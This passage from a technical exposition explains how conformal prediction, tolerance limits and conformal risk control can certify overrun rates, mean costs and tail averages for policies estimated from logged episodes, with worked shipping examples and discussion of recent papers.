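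Pournaderi also proves that, for any rule for setting a single threshold, the coverage error is at least of the order √(w₂ε(1 − ε)/n) for some cost distributions, where w₂ is the average squared ratio. In the coin example, w₂ is only 87 after 20 steps, so a better method might need much less data than the methods in the table, but the requirement would still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

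Gan and colleagues avoid the long product by using shorter windows, but a certificate would then also need a bound on the error of their learned model.

### What errors in the weights do to a certificate

With estimated weights, the average share of episodes above a conformal limit can be as high as α + Δ_w, where Δ_w is the coverage loss from the earlier section. Markov's inequality then gives

P(M > ε) ≤ (α + Δ_w)/ε,

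where M is again the share of future episodes above the limit from a given log. For ε = 5% and α = 0.25%, a loss of 0.02 adds 0.4 to the failure probability, raising the bound from 5% to 45%. The estimated ship weights had a Δ_w of 0.12, which would put the bound above 100%.

Most of this damage comes from the Markov step. Pournaderi shows that an error in the weights shifts the overrun rate that a weighted quantile certifies, without changing the confidence level. The same is true of rejection sampling, because the kept episodes are still independent even though they come from a slightly wrong distribution. If the estimated weights average 1, the shift is at most Δ_w. A team that knew Δ_w was at most 0.02 could aim for 3% overruns and still certify 5% with 95% confidence, using 99 kept episodes instead of 59.

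In practice the team doesn't know Δ_w. It can also be pessimistic, since an error affects coverage only if it is related to the cost. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, logistic regression produced a weighted distribution that differed from the true one by 2 to 6 percentage points overall, but the resulting error in coverage was at most half a point. A more flexible estimator had a similarly small coverage error but estimated the largest ratio as 36 when it was about 4. This made the correction γ so large that the certified set included every outcome.

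Small errors in the estimated ratios also build up over an episode. Suppose an analyst in the coin example estimates that the behaviour policy takes the first action 52% of the time instead of 50%. The estimated ratios then correspond to a target policy that takes the first action 73.5% of the time instead of 75%. After one decision, the estimated overrun rate could be wrong by up to 1.5 percentage points. After 20, the error could be about 6 points, which is more than the 5% limit. Intervals for the ratios widen in the same way. If each step's ratio is known to within 10%, the product over 20 steps could be anywhere from 0.12 to 6.7 times the estimate.

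Many teams would have to estimate the behaviour policy from the same log they use to set the limit, whereas most of the results above assume separate data. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that coverage can vary less with ratios estimated from the same data than with the true ratios. A bootstrap can measure this variation if it re-estimates the weights for every resample. These results hold for large samples and require a correct parametric model of the ratios, so they don't give an exact guarantee for a small log.

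### When a conformal limit is worth the detour

A team with a fixed budget can bound the overrun rate directly, without a conformal limit. The weighted count of overruns requires the same assumptions as rejection sampling: independent episodes, known ratios and a known b. It needs more data than rejection sampling before it can certify anything, but it uses the whole log and gives every analyst the same answer.

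In a large log, which bound is tighter depends on the ratios of the over-budget episodes. Suppose b = 20, the log has 100,000 episodes and the target policy exceeds the budget 2% of the time. Rejection sampling keeps about 5,000 episodes and typically gives an upper bound of 2.4%. The weighted count gives about 2.3% if the over-budget episodes all have a ratio of 1, and 2.7% if they all have a ratio of 20.

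Other direct methods suit teams that are less sure of their ratios or plans. UnO, for instance, works without b. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) weights each miss by its ratio and gives limits that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a team can keep adding to the log and checking the result. This method still needs the ratios.

Conformal scores are more useful when the limit should depend on the starting state, because UnO and the bands of Huang and colleagues don't adapt to that state, as Taufiq and colleagues point out. A team could apply rejection sampling, calculate conformal scores for the kept episodes and choose the rank by the exact rule. A shipping company would then have separate limits for calm days and storms, with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all passages exceed their own limit.

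Rejection sampling is also a good choice when the log is small and b is low, because the binomial rule is exact.

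## From a conformal limit to a bound on the mean or the tail average

Neither a tolerance limit nor a prediction limit shows how much the episodes above it cost, so neither bounds the expected cost J without outside knowledge of the highest costs.

A longer log doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one policy always costs 5, while another costs 5 except in one episode in a million, which costs a billion. The second policy's mean is 1,005, but 99.9% of its logs of 1,000 episodes contain only 5s. A method that gave an upper bound below 1,005 for such a log would fail almost every time for the second policy. Replacing the billion with a larger number rules out any other finite bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the general form of this argument, a classical theorem of Bahadur and Savage.

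The difficulty affects only upper bounds. High costs in a log are evidence that the mean is high, so a team can show that a policy is over budget knowing only that costs are never negative. To show that it is within budget, the team needs another assumption. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual options: a known range, a limit on the variance, or a condition on the tail.

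### With a known maximum

The simplest option is a maximum cost M. If a voyage has at most 50 steps and no step can cost more than 20, then M is 1,000. Let q be a tolerance limit for a share 1 − ε of episodes. Episodes within the limit cost at most q and the others cost at most M, so

J ≤ (1 − ε)q + εM,

with the same confidence as the tolerance limit. For q = 25, ε = 5% and M = 1,000, the bound is 23.75 + 50 = 73.75. A policy that passes a 5% chance constraint could therefore have a mean of almost three times the budget.

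To certify a mean of 25 this way, the team needs a limit well below 25 and a much smaller ε. With q = 15, ε can be about 1%, which takes at least 299 episodes.

A conformal prediction limit U guarantees less. Any cost is at most U, plus M if the episode exceeds U. Taking expectations gives

J ≤ E[U] + αM.

E[U] is the average limit over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. Suppose a policy costs 5 in 90% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 10%, so its mean cost is 104.5. The 95% limit from 19 episodes is the highest cost among them. This limit is 1,000 in 86.5% of calibration sets and 5 in the other 13.5%, so E[U] is about 866 and the inequality holds easily. But a team whose limit is 5 would calculate 5 + 50 = 55, about half the true mean. A tolerance limit avoids this problem.

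Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye (2024), in *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions*, replace M with an assumption about how outcomes fall around a central value, such as the mean. If U is below J, every episode that costs J or more also exceeds U. Let b be the share of such episodes. The chance of exceeding U is then at least b × P(U < J), and it is at most α, so

P(U < J) ≤ α/b.

For a symmetric distribution, b is at least 50%, so a 95% prediction limit is a 90% confidence bound on the mean. For Policy B, b is 20% and the confidence falls to 75%. For Policy A, b is 4%, so α/b is more than 1 and the result gives no guarantee. The paper's experiments were more encouraging, with intervals that covered the noise-free value more often than the noisy outcome, but they used symmetric noise, which is the easy case.

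### Adding up the whole band

One tolerance limit uses a single point of the cost distribution. A confidence band on the whole distribution gives a tighter bound on the mean, because

J = ∫ (1 − F(c)) dc, from 0 to M.

To see why, imagine counting a cost of 60 one unit at a time. The episode contributes to every unit from 0 to 60, and 1 − F(c) is the share of episodes that reach beyond c. If F₋ is the lower curve of the band, the true share is at most 1 − F₋(c) everywhere, so

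J ≤ ∫ (1 − F₋(c)) dc.

Chandak and colleagues describe these areas for returns, where the upper curve gives the cautious bound, and trace the idea for the mean to a 1969 report by Anderson. The tail average needs only one change. The worst share ε of episodes can never make up more than ε of all episodes, so the analyst caps the height at ε and divides the area by ε:

tail average ≤ (1/ε) ∫ min(ε, 1 − F₋(c)) dc.

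The earlier band had lower bounds of 70%, 91% and 96% at costs of 10, 25 and 60. With M = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the areas are as follows:

| Range of costs | Most episodes that can cost more | Area for the mean | Area with the share capped at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 100% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 25 | 30% | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 25 to 60 | 9% | 3.15 | 1.75 |
| 60 to 1,000 | 4% | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Total | | 55.25 | 40.6 |

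The mean is at most 55.25, whereas using only the limit of 60 for 96% of episodes would give a bound of 97.6. The tail average is at most 40.6/0.05 = 812. In both cases, most of the total comes from the last row, for which the log provides the least information.

A 95% tolerance limit alone can't bound the tail average below M, because all of the worst 5% of episodes might cost M. This is true even for Policy B, whose tail average is only 60, compared with 801 for Policy A. To bound the tail average at 25 when M = 1,000, a team has to show that fewer than 0.125% of episodes cost anything near M, which takes at least about 2,400 episodes at 95% confidence. A tail average within budget guarantees that the mean and the 95% quantile are also within budget.

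The choice of M can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose Policy B itself produces 400 episodes in exactly the expected proportions. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on the error of an observed distribution, puts the lower curve 6.1 percentage points below the observed one. If the team knows that no episode can cost more than 60, the bound on J is 19.4 and the policy passes. If it knows only that M is 1,000, the same data give a bound of 76.9. The extra 57.5 comes from applying the 6.1-point gap to the range from 60 to 1,000, where no costs were observed.

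For the mean alone, a direct bound is usually tighter than one from a band. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) studies one such method. It needs a known range but is valid at any sample size, and it is asymptotically efficient, so in large samples it wastes almost nothing. ("Inadmissible" means that some other valid interval is never wider and sometimes narrower.)

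### From the mean back to the overrun rate

The opposite conversion needs no maximum, only costs that are never negative. Markov's inequality, applied here to the cost itself, gives

P(C ≥ d) ≤ J/d.

Policy B's mean of 16 therefore shows only that at most 16/25 = 64% of its episodes reach the budget, while the true share is 20%. The inequality can't be tightened without more information, because a policy that costs 25 in 64% of episodes and 0 in the rest also has a mean of 16. To guarantee an overrun rate of at most 5% from the mean alone, a team would have to keep the mean at or below 1.25, one twentieth of the budget.

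### Choosing a setting to control expected loss

Conformal methods can also control a mean directly if the team has something to adjust. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting λ, where higher values are more cautious. Each calibration example has a loss Lᵢ(λ) that never rises as λ rises and never exceeds a known maximum B. The team picks the lowest λ for which

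[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B]/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The B stands in for the next example's unknown loss. The guarantee is that the expected loss on that example is at most α.

The proof resembles the rank argument. Suppose the team could see all n + 1 losses and chose the lowest λ that brought their average to α or below. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most α. The actual rule uses B in place of the missing loss. Since B is at least as large as that loss, the rule gives a λ at least as high, and raising λ can't raise the loss. If the loss is 1 when a cost exceeds λ and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to the ordinary conformal limit.

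For example, a shipping company might set aside a reserve λ for each passage and want the expected shortfall to be at most 8. The shortfall is C − λ if the cost exceeds the reserve and zero otherwise. The three most expensive of the nine earlier passages cost 14, 22 and 41, and we assume no passage can cost more than 50. With a reserve of 16.5, the only nonzero shortfalls are 5.5 and 24.5. Adding B = 50 to their sum gives 80, and dividing by 10 gives 8.

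*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) allows B to depend on the setting. With a reserve of λ, the shortfall is at most 50 − λ, and using this bound instead of 50 lowers the necessary reserve from 16.5 to 11.75.

The loss must never increase as λ increases. Without that condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. They fix this by replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting the average loss in the same way, which gives a lower curve. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives guarantees from stability, meaning that the chosen setting hardly changes when one example is left out.

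### What an average over logs can certify

Like marginal coverage, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on marking tumours in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of tumour pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average was only about a tenth of a standard deviation below the target, so many splits must have exceeded it.

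Such a guarantee adds no information about one fixed policy. J doesn't depend on the log, so "the expected cost is at most 25" is either true or false, and averaging over logs doesn't change which. The theorem also assumes that the most cautious setting keeps every loss within α, so if there is only one setting, the team has to assume the bound it wanted to prove.

The guarantee becomes informative when the data determine which policy is deployed. Suppose a procedure either deploys Policy A or keeps a fallback policy with an expected cost of 20, and guarantees an expected cost of at most 25. It can then deploy Policy A for at most about 20% of logs, since 0.2 × 44.8 + 0.8 × 20 is just under 25. The guarantee is an average over logs, so a company that runs the procedure at hundreds of sites with separate logs can rely on it. A regulator examining a single site that got Policy A would find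 a policy with an expected cost of 44.8, even though the guarantee holds.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the stronger guarantee that the regulator needs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the chosen setting has an expected loss of at most α. The procedure can fail only if the team draws a bad calibration set, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

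The method computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each setting and chooses the lowest λ such that the bound is below α at that setting and every more cautious one. Because the true expected loss falls steadily as λ increases, the choice can be wrong only if the bound fails at the point where the loss crosses α. The method therefore doesn't have to divide δ among the settings.

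The extra confidence requires a lower observed loss. With 1,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1 and α = 10%, conformal risk control accepts an observed average loss of up to 9.91%. With δ = 10%, the high-probability method based on Hoeffding's inequality requires an average below 6.6%. Bates and colleagues include the Hoeffding version only as an illustration and recommend bounds that adapt to the variance, or the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no losses. Hulsman shows that for a yes-or-no loss the high-probability method gives the tolerance limit, just as conformal risk control gives the prediction limit.

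Learn-then-Test, the approach behind Haroon and Fleming's certificates for training data, does not require losses to fall steadily. It tests each setting separately and corrects for the number of tests, which Yeh and colleagues say typically makes its bounds looser. For a single fixed policy, there is only one setting to test, so both high-probability methods reduce to an ordinary confidence bound on J.

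### Conformal Policy Control

Applying these methods to a policy raises a further problem, because a company can calculate from old passages what shortfall any reserve would have left, but not what a passage would have cost if the ship had acted differently. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the setting to change the policy and keeps the loss fixed.

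They start with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is already at most α, and an optimised policy π that nobody has tested. The constraint is the standard one, on the expected loss. The deployed policy chooses action a in context x with probability proportional to

min(π(a|x), β π₀(a|x)).

The cap β limits how much more likely an action can become relative to the others. Suppose the safe policy holds speed 10% of the time and the optimised policy does so 80% of the time. The mixture holds speed 33% of the time with β = 1 and 50% with β = 2. The cap has no effect once β reaches 8. When β is very low, the mixture is the same as the safe policy.

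The method chooses β by starting at a low value and increasing it. At each value, it weights the logged losses by how likely their actions are under the capped policy, then adds B times the largest weight the next action could have. It stops before this total first exceeds α. Estimating every candidate's loss and picking the least cautious one that looks safe would instead favour candidates whose losses happen to be underestimated from the log.

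The expected loss can rise and fall as β increases, so the original proof doesn't apply. Prinster and colleagues prove instead that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen β changes on average when one calibration example replaces another. For a yes-or-no loss with α = 20% and ε = 5%, the guarantee is 24%. For a cost with a budget of 25 and a maximum of 1,000, the same ε gives 73.75. This matches the earlier bound from a tolerance limit because the algebra is the same, although ε now stands for instability.

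The theorem requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute. The experiments used estimates, so their results are evidence about the practical method and not a test of the theorem. The researchers report most of them in graphs:

- In active learning, where a model chooses its own training examples, the method kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets while the model's error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.
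- In a search for better sequences, modelled on protein design, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better sequences, probably because the search wasted fewer trials.
- In an optimisation task with a 40% target, the controlled version stayed below the target at all three exploration levels, and the standard method exceeded it at all three.

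All three experiments used yes-or-no constraints, for which the expected loss is the violation rate. They provide little evidence about costs like Policy A's, where B is large and rare.

Prinster and colleagues draw the deployed policy's actions by rejection sampling, in which they propose an action and may discard it before using it. This suits a protein sequence or a written answer, but a passage can't be discarded once a ship has made it. A policy with many steps would therefore need control at each step, and the ratios would multiply as before.

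The conformal policy control paper also distinguishes regulating a policy from certifying it. Unlike Thomas's deploy-or-refuse rule, conformal policy control can make an unsafe policy usable by holding it closer to a safe one. Its guarantee averages over calibration data, which the paper calls the natural guarantee for deployment across a population. This guarantee is reasonable for someone who runs the procedure many times, but a single deployed policy can still have an expected loss above α.

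### Controlling the tail average

Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether conformal risk control could handle the tail average. Yeh and colleagues solved this with a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev. For any fixed number t,

tail average ≤ t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/ε,

with equality at the best t. The right-hand side is an ordinary mean, and it still falls as the setting becomes more cautious, so the same rule can control it. For Policy B and the worst 5%, t = 60 gives exactly 60, while t = 25 gives 165. The team has to choose t using separate data.

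Dividing by ε increases the maximum loss. With M = 1,000 and a 5% tail, the transformed cost can reach 20,000. Even if every logged episode had zero cost, the team would need 799 episodes before it could accept a tail average of 25 under this rule.

Yeh and colleagues used the method to limit the tail average of losses for a battery that buys and sells electricity. As in conformal risk control, the guarantee applies to a setting chosen from the data and holds on average over calibration sets. For a fixed policy, a team could choose t in advance and compute an ordinary confidence bound for the right-hand side.

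These methods assume that conditions stay the same. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the same formula for data that drift or that an adversary chooses. Its method adjusts decisions as losses arrive, so it controls a running system and doesn't certify a policy before deployment.
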